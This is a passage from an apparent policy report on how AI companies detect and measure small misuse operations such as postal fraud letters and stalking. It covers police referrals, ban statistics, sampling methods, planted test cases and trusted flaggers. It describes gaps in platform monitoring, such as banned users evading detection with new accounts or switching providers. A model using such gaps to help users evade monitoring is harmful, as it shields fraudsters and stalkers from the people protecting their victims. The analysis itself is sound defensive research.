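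The policy is nevertheless firmer than the 2025 version, under which, according to Gizmodo, reviewers "can report" a user they consider an imminent threat. Anthropic's published rule, which resembles that older version, allows the company to disclose user information if it believes there is an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either.

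OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is about two a day for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear how much the new criteria changed the threshold for referral. It also didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest, help for the user, or nothing. The company plans to publish data and anonymized examples in its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

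Anthropic publishes even less about violence. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 but no number of police referrals over violence. Most of those reports began with a file that matched known abuse material. Such a match is much easier to count and justify than a judgement about what someone might do.

These rules would do little for the pensioners who received the fake water-company letter. A reviewer who recognized the fraud could ban the writer, but nothing in the letter suggests imminent physical harm. The pensioners could lose their money without hearing that the AI company had found him.

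### Does a single victim rank low?

No major AI company appears to publish the order in which its reviewers take flagged cases. OpenAI says only that reviewers may deprioritize cases they consider low risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the number of people in danger affects how soon a case is reviewed.

It would be reasonable to review flagged cases in order of expected victims. Suppose one user has a 1% chance of shooting 20 people and another has a 10% chance of killing his former wife. The expected number of victims is 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so reviewers would read the possible mass shooting first, although the second user is ten times as likely to attack. That does little harm if they reach both cases the same day. But if 1,200 cases arrive daily and reviewers can read only 1,000, the same kind of case will be left out every day, and threats to one person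 could go unread indefinitely.

Neither Tumbler Ridge nor the Doe lawsuit is evidence that this happens. Reviewers examined the Tumbler Ridge account, and Doe alleges that a person reviewed her stalker's account the day after it was flagged. She also alleges that her own report got a reply within a day and then stalled, but that could happen to a report about any number of victims.

Anthropic's reports to the San Francisco police also suggest that a threat to a few people can get high priority. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes at least nine reports this year about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic reported some of these even though its own security staff doubted they were credible. The Focal is a little-known outlet, so this evidence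 should be treated with caution. An employer also has good reason to be careful about its staff and can easily confirm who they are and where they work, whereas reviewers usually know much less about someone like a user's former girlfriend.

The requirement that a threat be "imminent" may disadvantage single victims more than any queue does. Stalking can go on for months without an attack ever being clearly about to happen. Doe told OpenAI in November that the harassment had lasted seven months, but the first explicit threat of physical injury in her complaint dates from December 31. A reviewer applying the referral criteria strictly in November might have decided against calling the police, but OpenAI could still have imposed a ban or warned Doe.

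Psychotherapists have a duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, and OpenAI denies that it has the same duty. If courts extended that duty to chatbot companies, it might cover someone like Doe, whom the user had named, more readily than a school that a user never mentioned. In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also denied any duty to warn and said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a later case with one intended victim, in which ChatGPT allegedly gave a North Carolina woman a plan to murder her husband.

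### Coming back after a ban

Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public.

When a banned user returns undetected on a new account, reviewers also lose the context they depend on. The new account has no history, so a remark that would alarm reviewers if they knew the user had been banned for violence looks like a stranger's first odd comment. Detectors that build a record for each account must start over too.

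ChatGPT seems to have detected some of the danger in her later conversations. OpenAI told the court in its December motion that ChatGPT had refused her requests over 1,800 times and had urged her over 500 times to seek professional help. OpenAI didn't divide these figures between the two accounts, but it also described cautious answers that led her to complain about recent updates. Those updates came in autumn 2025, months after the ban, so she was presumably using the second account. Either the refusals on that account produced no flag that reached a reviewer, or a reviewer saw one and didn't connect it with the June case.

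She then wrote that she would use another company's model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. Strict refusals and bans can therefore leave a company unable to monitor a dangerous user, while the next company starts with no record of that person. This is a reason to decide whether to make a referral at the time of the ban, since the company may never have more evidence. The same risk applies to the measures OpenAI announced in October 2026, under which ChatGPT will end conversations that fixate on violence and OpenAI may pause the account if they continue. A pause may give someone time to calm down, or it may lead them to switch to another company's model.

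### The case against hindsight

The reviewers who read the Tumbler Ridge conversations in June 2025 didn't know what would follow, unlike anyone reading them now. They presumably also read many violent fantasies, crime stories and furious complaints from people who never hurt anyone. In the invented example above, 891 of the 900 users with serious but incomplete signs would not have attacked. A reviewer who referred none of them would be right 99% of the time but would miss all nine attackers.

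Because lawsuits select cases by outcome, they make reviewers' decisions harder to judge. A court may read the one flagged account whose owner killed someone, but not the hundreds of similar accounts whose owners did nothing. To judge whether OpenAI's reviewers were careless, it would help to give experienced investigators a mixed set of old cases, with the outcomes removed, and ask which they would have referred.

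Restoring accounts is also a normal and necessary part of review. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations, and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal, or about 230 a day. Roughly 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 3% in the previous six months. Most of the users whose accounts were restored were probably harmless, and never reversing a ban would be unfair to them. Occasionally a reviewer will restore a dangerous person's account, and the company may not find out unless a victim or the police tell it.

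The argument that a danger was clear only in hindsight is weaker when someone warned of it at the time. If British Columbia is right that OpenAI's safety staff wanted to call the police in June 2025, they reached that view before the shooting. Similarly, Doe wrote to OpenAI two months before the arrest.

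## How can undetected misuse be measured?

People can debate how OpenAI handled the Tumbler Ridge account because the company's system flagged the account and staff read it. When no system flags a user and no victim complains, the company doesn't know about the misuse and can only estimate how many such users it has. The figures that AI companies publish regularly are little help, because they count only the misuse that the companies caught.

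### What bans, appeals and reports count

The table below combines Anthropic's latest figures with those in three earlier releases, the oldest of which is Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
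| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. More misuse, more users and better detection may all have contributed. Better detection alone could explain the rise only if Anthropic had previously caught at most about an eighth of the accounts that broke its rules.

The count may also have come to cover more kinds of violation. In August 2025, Anthropic described these bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy. The two later releases add violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported countries, and a person who used Claude from an unsupported country may have harmed nobody. The figures also count accounts, so banning a reseller's pool of 5,000 adds as much to the total as banning 5,000 people with one account each, like the man with the water letter.

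Appeals are evidence only about mistaken bans. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, which is a minimum count of mistaken bans because most banned users never appealed. If bans were mistaken as often among users who didn't appeal as among those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably well below that, since innocent people have more reason to appeal.

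Reports of child abuse material depend heavily on what is easy to detect. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in the same six months, 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Only 193 fell into the category that includes grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a child. Of these harms, grooming is the most similar to a small operation with one victim. The low number could mean that few people use Claude for grooming, or that grooming is much harder to recognize than a known file.

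OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the same period, over eight times as many. OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, so this doesn't mean there were eight times as many offenders. The page gives no totals for bans or appeals.

European law requires more detail, but the resulting figures are hard to compare. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company sorts its actions by type of violation and detection method, but one item can lead to several actions, and a warning counts as a suspension. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai.

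### Reading a random sample

The most direct way to look for missed misuse is to read a random sample of all conversations, whether or not a classifier flagged them. If a share *p* of all conversations is misuse, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a sample contains no misuse, setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the misuse rate, which is very close to 3/*n*.

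For a clean sample of 10,000 conversations, the limit is 0.03%, which allows for up to 30,000 cases of misuse in 100 million conversations. If there were 1,000 cases, as in the earlier base-rate example, a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. The company would need 300,000 clean conversations to show that the rate was below one in 100,000, and nearly 10 million conversations to estimate a rate of that size to within about 20%.

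A sample of unflagged conversations can also give an estimate of recall. Suppose the company's detector caught 900 real cases, and a sample of one million of the 100 million unflagged conversations contains one more. The best estimate is that the detector missed 100 cases, for a recall of 90%. But a single case is very little evidence, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 560, and recall anywhere from 62% to above 99%.

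Having a language model read the conversations is affordable. At the price Anthropic's researchers estimated for Clio, summarizing a million conversations would cost about $500. Accuracy is the bigger obstacle, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains in describing how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures harmful content. False alarms inflate the measured rate. With the figures from the earlier base-rate example (misuse at one in 100,000 and a false positive rate of 0.1%), the measured rate would be roughly 100 times too high.

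There is a standard correction. If the model has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This works well for common violations, but for very rare ones, *f* has to be known with great precision. In the example, an error of 0.001 percentage points in *f* would be as large as the rate the company is trying to measure. The company would do better to have people check everything the model marks, about 1,000 conversations in a sample of a million. The model would still miss some violations, so the company would also need to test the model's recall.

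A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous text. A reader who came across the water-company letter would probably mark it as harmless, as the classifier did. Random sampling therefore measures only how much *recognizable* misuse the detectors missed. If readers find no misuse in a sample, that is weak evidence that its letters, love messages and other texts with both honest and harmful uses were harmless.

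### Sampling rare groups more heavily

A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include only about 100 in a language that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Even if those 100 showed no misuse, the misuse rate in that language could be almost 3%, which is 100 times the upper limit for a sample of 10,000 with no misuse. This uncertainty matters because classifiers tend to perform worst in languages with little training text.

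To lower the limit to 0.03% for that language, the company would have to read 10,000 of its conversations, or one in ten of that language's conversations if total traffic is 100 million. Doing the same for 50 languages would take 500,000 conversations. To estimate the overall rate, the company would then weight each language's rate by its share of traffic, so that heavy sampling of small languages doesn't distort the result.

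Sampling by region works the same way, except that the user's location may not be the victim's. Sampling by type of harm is harder, because someone has to read a conversation to know what harm it involves. Classifier scores can serve as a rough substitute. At Pinterest, an item's chance of being sampled depends on its number of views and its risk score from the site's safety models. The estimate then corrects for this, so an item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. Dobi and colleagues report that using risk scores made rule-breaking items 6 to 11 times as common in the samples.

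Risk scores help only with misuse that a classifier can at least partly detect. Suppose one million of the 100 million conversations have a raised score, and the company reads 50,000 of those and 50,000 of the other 99 million. If it finds 50 cases among the raised scores, it can estimate that there are about 1,000 such cases. If it finds none among the rest, there could still be as many as about 5,900. An ordinary random sample of 100,000 would have put that limit near 3,000. The water letter would probably have a low score, so this scheme measures misuse of that kind less precisely than an ordinary random sample would. Putting too much weight on the scores can make even the overall estimate less precise. In one of the Pinterest simulations, the most aggressive setting produced error margins almost three times as wide as the usual one.

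The estimate also depends on whether the company samples conversations or accounts. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the condition looks seven times as common when users are counted. A sample of conversations over-represents large operations, so a company that wants to count small ones should sample accounts and read or summarize each account's whole history.

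### How social media companies do it

Social media companies already use random samples to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Google's *Transparency Report* says YouTube draws a sample of views and sends the videos to reviewers. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content for 0.20–0.21%.

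These prevalence estimates include content that no detector flagged and no user reported, so they are much better evidence than a count of removals. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence on Pinterest was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports, which makes reports a poor substitute for measuring prevalence.

Measured prevalence can also change when users' experience hasn't. On Instagram, measured nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that YouTube's rate rose slightly after the platform adopted stricter gambling rules. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in its next reports, which makes the latest figures harder to compare with older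 ones.

The bigger problem for small, local harms is that prevalence counts views. A video that humiliates one girl in front of 30 classmates adds 30 views to the total, while a violent clip that goes viral may add 30 million. Halving the number of humiliating videos would hardly change prevalence. Dobi and colleagues suggest measuring the share of users who saw at least one harmful item, but leave this for future work. That measure would still count the girl and her classmates equally.

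An AI company can't copy the method directly, because usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and the person it may harm is elsewhere.

### Comparing two lists

Outsiders find some misuse that the company misses, and the overlap between their list of cases and the company's gives an estimate of the total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some and checking how many of a later catch have tags.

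Suppose a company finds 60 operations in a year, outsiders find 40 that used the company's model, and 6 are on both lists. The company found 6 of the outsiders' 40, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all operations, the total is 60 / 0.15 = 400. Together the lists contain 94 different operations, which leaves 306 that nobody found. With an overlap of only six, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 200 to 1,050.

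The calculation assumes that an operation on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Large operations break this assumption because they are easier for everyone to find. Here is a world that would produce the same lists on average:

| | Operations that exist | Found by company | Found by outsiders | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 | 42 (21%) | 28 (14%) | 5.88 |
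| Small | 1,800 | 18 (1%) | 12 (0.67%) | 0.12 |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 6 |

The estimate is still 400, but the true total is 2,000, and nearly all the operations left out are small.

Estimating each size separately works for the large operations, where 42 × 28 / 5.88 gives the correct 200. For the small ones, the most likely overlap is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. If the company found none of the outsiders' 12 small operations, it could conclude only that it probably finds fewer than 22% of all small operations. That implies a total of at least about 80, when there are actually 1,800.

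Tips also inflate the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. When OpenAI alerted Anthropic to the Kenyan account, for example, one company's discovery caused the other's. A comparison should count such a case only for the company that found it first. The estimate can instead be too high if the two sources look in different places. Outsiders who read Bangla and a classifier that works best in English would rarely find the same operation.

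Outsiders often can't compile their list because they don't know which model, if any, an operation used, as with the emails about gas heaters. They also can't get the company's list from its threat reports, which include only selected cases.

### Planting test cases

A company can create test cases of misuse itself, so that it knows how many there are. Its staff would run simulated small operations through ordinary-looking accounts, with colleagues playing the victims, and wouldn't tell the monitoring team which accounts were tests. For each operation, they would record whether a classifier flagged it, whether a reviewer opened the flag, what the reviewer decided, and how long each step took.

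If the monitoring team found 12 of 100 test operations, recall per operation would be 12%, with a plausible range of about 6–20%. The detailed records would be at least as useful. If they showed that classifiers flagged 60 of the operations but reviewers opened only 12 of the flags, a better classifier would help little. Running the same fraud with one, five and fifty conversations, in English and in Bangla, would also directly measure how much size and language affect detection. The tests have to run long enough, because a one-week test counts an operation as missed even if the team would have found it in the third week.

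The main weakness of testing with simulated misuse is that staff can simulate only what they can imagine. They may write requests that are more blatant than a real fraudster's, and a new test account lacks the ordinary history of a real person's account. Basing the tests on local cases that police or victims later exposed would help make them more realistic. Someone would also have to step in before a reviewer reported a simulated threat to the police.

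Anthropic may already have the data for one such test. Nearly all the transcripts flagged in its search for biological misuse came from its own teams or from people testing its safeguards. If Anthropic knows how many harmful transcripts those people produced in that period, it can work out what share the search found. Published accounts of the search don't include the total they produced.

Outsiders can test a company's complaint system by submitting planted reports. In September 2025, researchers used an account for a fictitious 13-year-old to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT and received one reply in two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The missing replies don't prove that nobody read the other reports, since OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) promises to tell people about enforcement only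 "as appropriate". Testing the detectors from outside is harder because the testers would need the company's permission to break its rules.

### Asking possible victims

Governments have a similar problem with fraud, since many victims never report it, so they survey a random sample of the public. The Office for National Statistics uses such a survey to estimate that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. The public reported 348,944 directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, or about one for every 13 estimated frauds.

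The ratio is rough because the survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes, and some of the frauds it counts date back to July 2024. Banks and other firms also pass on large numbers of cases through industry bodies. But these differences don't easily explain such a wide gap, and it was similar in the year to March 2025, when the Office for National Statistics estimated 4.2 million frauds and victims reported 299,046. Many victims have little reason to report. In that year, over a million of the frauds caused no loss, and banks or others fully reimbursed the victims in 70% of those that did.

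Stalking shows a similar gap. About 1.9 million people said they had experienced it in the year to March 2026, while police recorded 142,918 stalking offences in the year to June.

Unlike the other methods, a survey can count victims whom no company or police force has heard from. But it would miss a pensioner who still believes she owed the reconnection fee, and it excludes people in care homes altogether. Surveys also measure rare crimes poorly. For robbery, the statisticians prefer police figures because the survey sample includes too few victims. A national survey would also include very few people from any one town.

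Most victims of fraud by post can't tell whether an AI model wrote the letter, let alone which one. A survey of victims can therefore show that this kind of fraud is rising, but not what any AI company missed. Investigators could estimate that better by taking a random sample of solved frauds, checking the offenders' devices for AI accounts, and asking each provider whether it had flagged those accounts. The sample would still leave out fraudsters the police never catch.

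### What companies have published, and what privacy rules allow

No major AI company appears to have published any of these measurements for small operations, though some may have made them privately. The closest public figures are OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. The estimates still show that an AI company can measure something that occurs in one message in 10,000. Misuse is probably harder to measure, because fraudsters have more reason to hide what they are doing than people in distress do. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse, by Guru and colleagues, is much more detailed but covers only accounts that Anthropic caught.

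Privacy law restricts random sampling but doesn't forbid it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may process personal data for a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The regulation also allows companies to reuse data for statistics, with safeguards, but limits them to the data they need. A company would therefore have to justify reading thousands of innocent conversations to find a few harmful ones, and be open with its users about doing so. OpenAI tells users that its team may review flagged content, but the same page doesn't mention people reading a random sample of the rest.

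Using a model to screen content first greatly reduces the intrusion. In the search for biological misuse, for example, Anthropic's staff had to read only 62 outside transcripts. Pinterest's system also protects users by labeling content without the user's identity, restricting access to the samples and limiting how long it keeps them.

For customers with zero data retention, a company has nothing stored to sample. It could still count automated flags, but the count would include all the false alarms.

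Pinterest also never uses the labels from its samples to remove content or punish users. This protects privacy and keeps the measurement independent of enforcement, but an AI company would find it hard to do the same. If its staff found a credible threat against a named woman in a random sample, they could hardly count it and do nothing else. They could count the case first and then pass it to reviewers, as long as the company had told users that this might happen.

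## What would help to find small operations, and what would it cost?

A classifier can't tell the fake water-company letter from a real one, but a pensioner can by phoning the water company. Some proposed remedies would give the AI company that kind of knowledge. Others would have it learn more about its users, or would catch the fraud without its help.

### Complaints from people who aren't customers

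A detector's flags are much more likely to be correct if it searches only accounts that someone has complained about. On the social network Tuenti, only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake, but that is 5,000 times the base rate of one in 100,000 used in the earlier examples. Suppose 5% of the accounts reported to an AI company are misusing its model. The illustrative detector, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, would then have a precision of 98%, compared with 0.9% when it searches all traffic. Innocent people who get reported may look more suspicious than the average user, but even if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, almost half of its flags would be correct. The company would also read only the conversations of people who had been reported.

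Tracing the letter to an account is hard. Jane Doe could give OpenAI her stalker's name and email address, but the pensioners have only the letter. A company could search its stored outputs for the letter's wording, but it would have to search everyone's conversations. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, warns that the state could seek a similar search through a "reverse-prompt warrant", which would identify anyone who entered a given prompt. A company that had already built such a search to help victims would find it hard to tell a court that the search was impossible.

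Some complaints will be malicious. A violent man could report his former wife's account to cut her off from advice. Futurism warns of "swatters", who could pose as someone else and make threats to ChatGPT so that the police raid that person's home. A complaint should therefore lead to a review, never to an automatic ban. Asking complainants for their names would deter some false reports but also some frightened victims. Some respondents to a European Data Protection Board consultation welcomed the board's view that platforms shouldn't have to identify people who report illegal content unless this is strictly necessary (EDPB, 2026).

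Someone also has to read the complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to provide accessible ways to report illegal content, but German consumer groups found that the largest platforms don't always comply, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. OpenAI answered only one of the 20 test reports researchers sent it in 2025. A reporting form that no one monitors could harm victims if they wait for a reply instead of calling the police.

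### Local organizations with priority access

A company can also prioritize reports from organizations it has reason to trust. The DSA makes this compulsory for online platforms. National regulators award "trusted flagger" status to bodies with expertise in a particular kind of illegal content, and platforms must handle their reports first and without undue delay, though they still decide what to do about them. *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries by November 2026. They include the Bank of Ireland for financial scams and Someturva for online harassment (The Brussels Times, *EU to tighten oversight of trusted flaggers for illegal online content*).

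Platforms have not always acted quickly on priority reports. The federation of German consumer organizations, a trusted flagger since June 2025, reported a supposed animal sanctuary that claimed to be close to bankruptcy and was selling "handmade" cow shoes for €25, when the same shoes cost €3 on Temu. Facebook took seven days to react, according to heise online. None of the federation's three reports to AliExpress in 2025 led to a removal, although one concerned a toy that cannot legally be sold in the EU.

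Most of the burden falls on the flaggers. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed staff at seven of these organizations. One had spent more than 200 hours getting accredited. Another described a platform that accepted ten links at a time, through a form that expired after an hour. The organizations received no extra money for the work and couldn't work outside their declared areas of expertise, even when a victim asked for help. The sample is small, and several of the organizations had only recently gained the status, but they had similar complaints about several platforms.

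Meta's Trusted Partner program, a voluntary scheme that began by 2018, has produced more evidence, though the two main accounts of it seem to conflict. For Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), the media charity Internews, itself a partner, consulted 24 of the 465 partners. Almost all those interviewed had waited more than a month for some replies, and Internews once waited 232 days. Meta objected that such a small sample didn't give an accurate picture of the program, according to Computing's *Meta Trusted Partner Program failing to fulfil core remit*. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* gives these figures:

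| | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |

Both accounts can be right. A median describes the typical case, and in 2022 almost a third of cases took longer than five days. If, hypothetically, 5% took over a month, a partner who sent 50 reports would have a 92% chance of at least one such delay. A report that never gets an answer has no response time, so it may not count towards the median.

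Who received the quick replies matters more for small operations. Ukrainian partners told Internews that since the 2022 invasion they usually heard back within 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months during a war that killed far more civilians. One partner said reports about activists usually got a response in under two weeks, but reports about gender-based violence took much longer or got none. Several partners skipped the official channel and got better results by messaging contacts at Meta directly, but a village charity that knows nobody there can't do this. DRF (2026), in a submission to Meta's Oversight Board, says abuse that resurfaces months or years later often loses priority, including with trusted partners.

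An AI company could run a similar scheme with advice centres, women's shelters and consumer groups. It already acts on tips from specialists, such as the one from All Eyes on Wagner about the Central African Republic. But a flagger can send Facebook a link to the offending post, whereas a shelter has only a threatening message and perhaps a suspicion that a chatbot wrote it. The shelter's report would be most useful if it also included the sender's name or email address. Coverage would also be thin, since 90 flaggers is about one for every five million people in the EU.

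Priority access also carries a political risk. The European Commission has proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek trusted flagger status and also be able to ask national authorities for removal orders. Jahangir reports that 28 rights groups want the Commission to withdraw the plan because platforms would treat the agency's reports as "proxy takedown orders". The Commission's own draft guidelines advise against combining the two roles. An AI company that gave the police priority access would face the same problem, but could reduce it by reserving that access for organizations with no power to punish anyone.

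### Sharing leads between companies

OpenAI noted in February 2026 that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, and that some operators use several AI models at different stages of their work. A shared lead can therefore expose an account that looks harmless on its own, as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operator did. Sharing a lead might also have helped after the Tumbler Ridge ban, since the user later wrote that she would switch to another company's model.

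The main drawback of sharing is that it spreads mistakes too. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If it had automatically shared the details of every banned user, other companies would have received at least 42,000 wrong warnings, and some of those people could have lost access to several services at once. Companies could limit the damage by sharing only serious cases that a person had reviewed, withdrawing a warning when an appeal succeeds, and using warnings only to decide which accounts to investigate, then banning a user only if they find evidence of their own. Sharing would still not prevent first offences, and the man with the water letter may only offend once.

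### Longer histories, regional staff and identity checks

A company that keeps conversations for longer can recognize a stalker who returns every few weeks, but it also holds more conversations that can leave the user's control. Christakis describes four ways this can happen: the company refers a conversation to the police, the state demands it, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains it, or a thief steals it. In December 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case that did not involve most of the people who wrote them.

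Companies can keep some context without keeping everything. A short record of worrying requests, like the one in Magnet, takes up less space and reveals less than full transcripts. But it would still be a list of suspicions about named customers, and anyone wrongly listed would have reason to want it deleted.

Staff with regional knowledge can use evidence that a distant reviewer would miss. Tech Policy Press' *More Questions Than Flags* reports that platforms often expect local groups to translate reports into English and explain the context, so hiring people who know the language would save both sides time. Meta's quick replies to Ukraine suggest that a company can provide this when it chooses to, although attention to the war and the number of staff assigned to it changed at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Covering one language around the clock takes about five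 full-time people, so 50 languages would take about 250. A company could save money by having regional staff handle complaints during working hours and ordinary reviewers handle emergencies at night.

Identity checks would make it harder for banned users to come back and for one person to run dozens of accounts. They suit uses that are both dangerous and easy to define, such as the advanced hacking work for which Anthropic already vets security professionals. Writing a letter about an unpaid bill is neither, and checking everyone who asks for one would burden millions of honest customers. A fraudster with a valid passport would still pass. The check might deter him or help the police later, but it wouldn't show that his letter was false.

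Such checks also create records of who asked what. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise online platforms to avoid age checks that reveal exactly who a user is. That advice is about protecting children and doesn't rule out vetting for risky work, but it is a reason not to demand a passport from every chatbot user.

### Catching the harm where it arrives

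When thirty pensioners each pay a fraudster a reconnection fee, the AI company has seen only one request for a letter, but the bank that holds his account can see thirty elderly strangers paying him the same amount within a few days. An institution that sees the victims can therefore notice even a small operation, whether the fraudster used a downloaded model, a zero-retention service or no AI at all.

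The bank could delay the payments and call a few of the customers. It faces the same base-rate problem as an AI company, but its mistakes do less harm. As an invented example, suppose one in 10,000 payments to a new payee is fraudulent, and a rule delays 60% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. Out of 10 million payments, the rule would delay 600 fraudulent ones and about 100,000 honest ones, or 167 honest payments for each fraudulent one. Most of the honest customers would lose a day, though a day can matter to someone buying a house. The bank can also ask the customer why she is paying, which an AI company cannot do.

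A public agency could reply automatically to every comment and ask the sender to confirm it. If the air district in Southern California had done this as the emails arrived, people whose names had been misused might have objected before the vote instead of months afterwards. Throwing out unconfirmed comments would silence the many honest people who would ignore the request, as most of the 172 people the district contacted did. The district could instead have told its board how many of the 20,000 emails were confirmed. Confirmation proves only that someone controls an email address, but checking by phone or post would cost more and put off more residents.

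At the school in Louisiana, the victims noticed the harm on the first day, but the adults failed to act on it. A clear procedure would name one member of staff to take such reports, keep the accused pupils away from the victims, and bring in the police before the messages disappear. Staff should record who saw an image and where, without collecting copies, because doing so could be illegal. This would take some training time and need safeguards for pupils who are falsely accused, but staff would not need to know which app made the pictures.

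Local detection can miss cases too. A stalker's file on a woman's daily movements may do no visible harm until he uses it, and a pensioner who believes she owed a fraudulent fee has no reason to report it. In these cases, the AI company may have the only early evidence.

### Should companies look harder at individual users?

British Columbia's government wants AI companies to do more. Besides suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, the province has asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Jane Doe's lawyers likewise argue that OpenAI should have acted on what it knew about her stalker. Both hold that a company that profits from private conversations and already scans them with software is responsible for what the software finds.

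Jenin Younes, a US civil liberties lawyer, says in Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, that forcing companies by law to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far for me". She also finds it hard to dismiss the worry that AI gives people information that could help them carry out mass killings. She is most doubtful about forcing companies that don't already screen conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic do, so her objection is weaker against requiring them to follow up on what they have already flagged than against requiring them to search for more.

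Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, doubts that current models can reliably distinguish a hypothetical conversation from one that will lead to harm. He says that a threshold set too low could wrongly flag a novelist working out a murder plot. A similar problem arose in August 2026, when Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police over an alleged threat to its chief executive. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police did not charge or detain him. Barez also says that identifying a credible threat may require looking at several of a user's interactions. Getting the context that would clear the novelist therefore means reading more of the novelist's conversations.

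Looking harder could also discourage people from asking for help. Christakis observes that people talk to chatbots as they once talked only to a doctor, a lawyer or a diary. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may keep quiet if he expects the police to hear about them. Some of this seems likely to happen, but it is hard to measure because logs don't record the questions people decide not to ask. Christakis wants clearer rules on referral and retention, and systems built so that even the company can't read some conversations. He acknowledges that a company can't step in to prevent harm when it can't read the conversation.

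More monitoring would also need more reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it already receives. A more sensitive detector would add to that backlog before it improved safety. One reviewer used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Supporters of monitoring can take the article as an argument for hiring, and critics can take it as evidence of how intrusive the work already is.

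Small harms may be better left to police, courts and local bodies, which can question witnesses and hear the accused. An AI company can only ban a man from its own product, but a court can order him not to contact his former girlfriend. However, a staff member at one trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that the arrangement felt like a way for platforms to push their responsibilities onto others. That complaint also applies to AI companies that expect charities to find misuse without pay.

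The two sides disagree most about searching the conversations of people nobody has complained about. They have less to disagree about when a victim has named an account and supplied evidence, as Doe did, because reading that account invades far fewer people's privacy. A company could start by answering such reports within a fixed time and publishing how often it meets that deadline.

### What the law makes companies report

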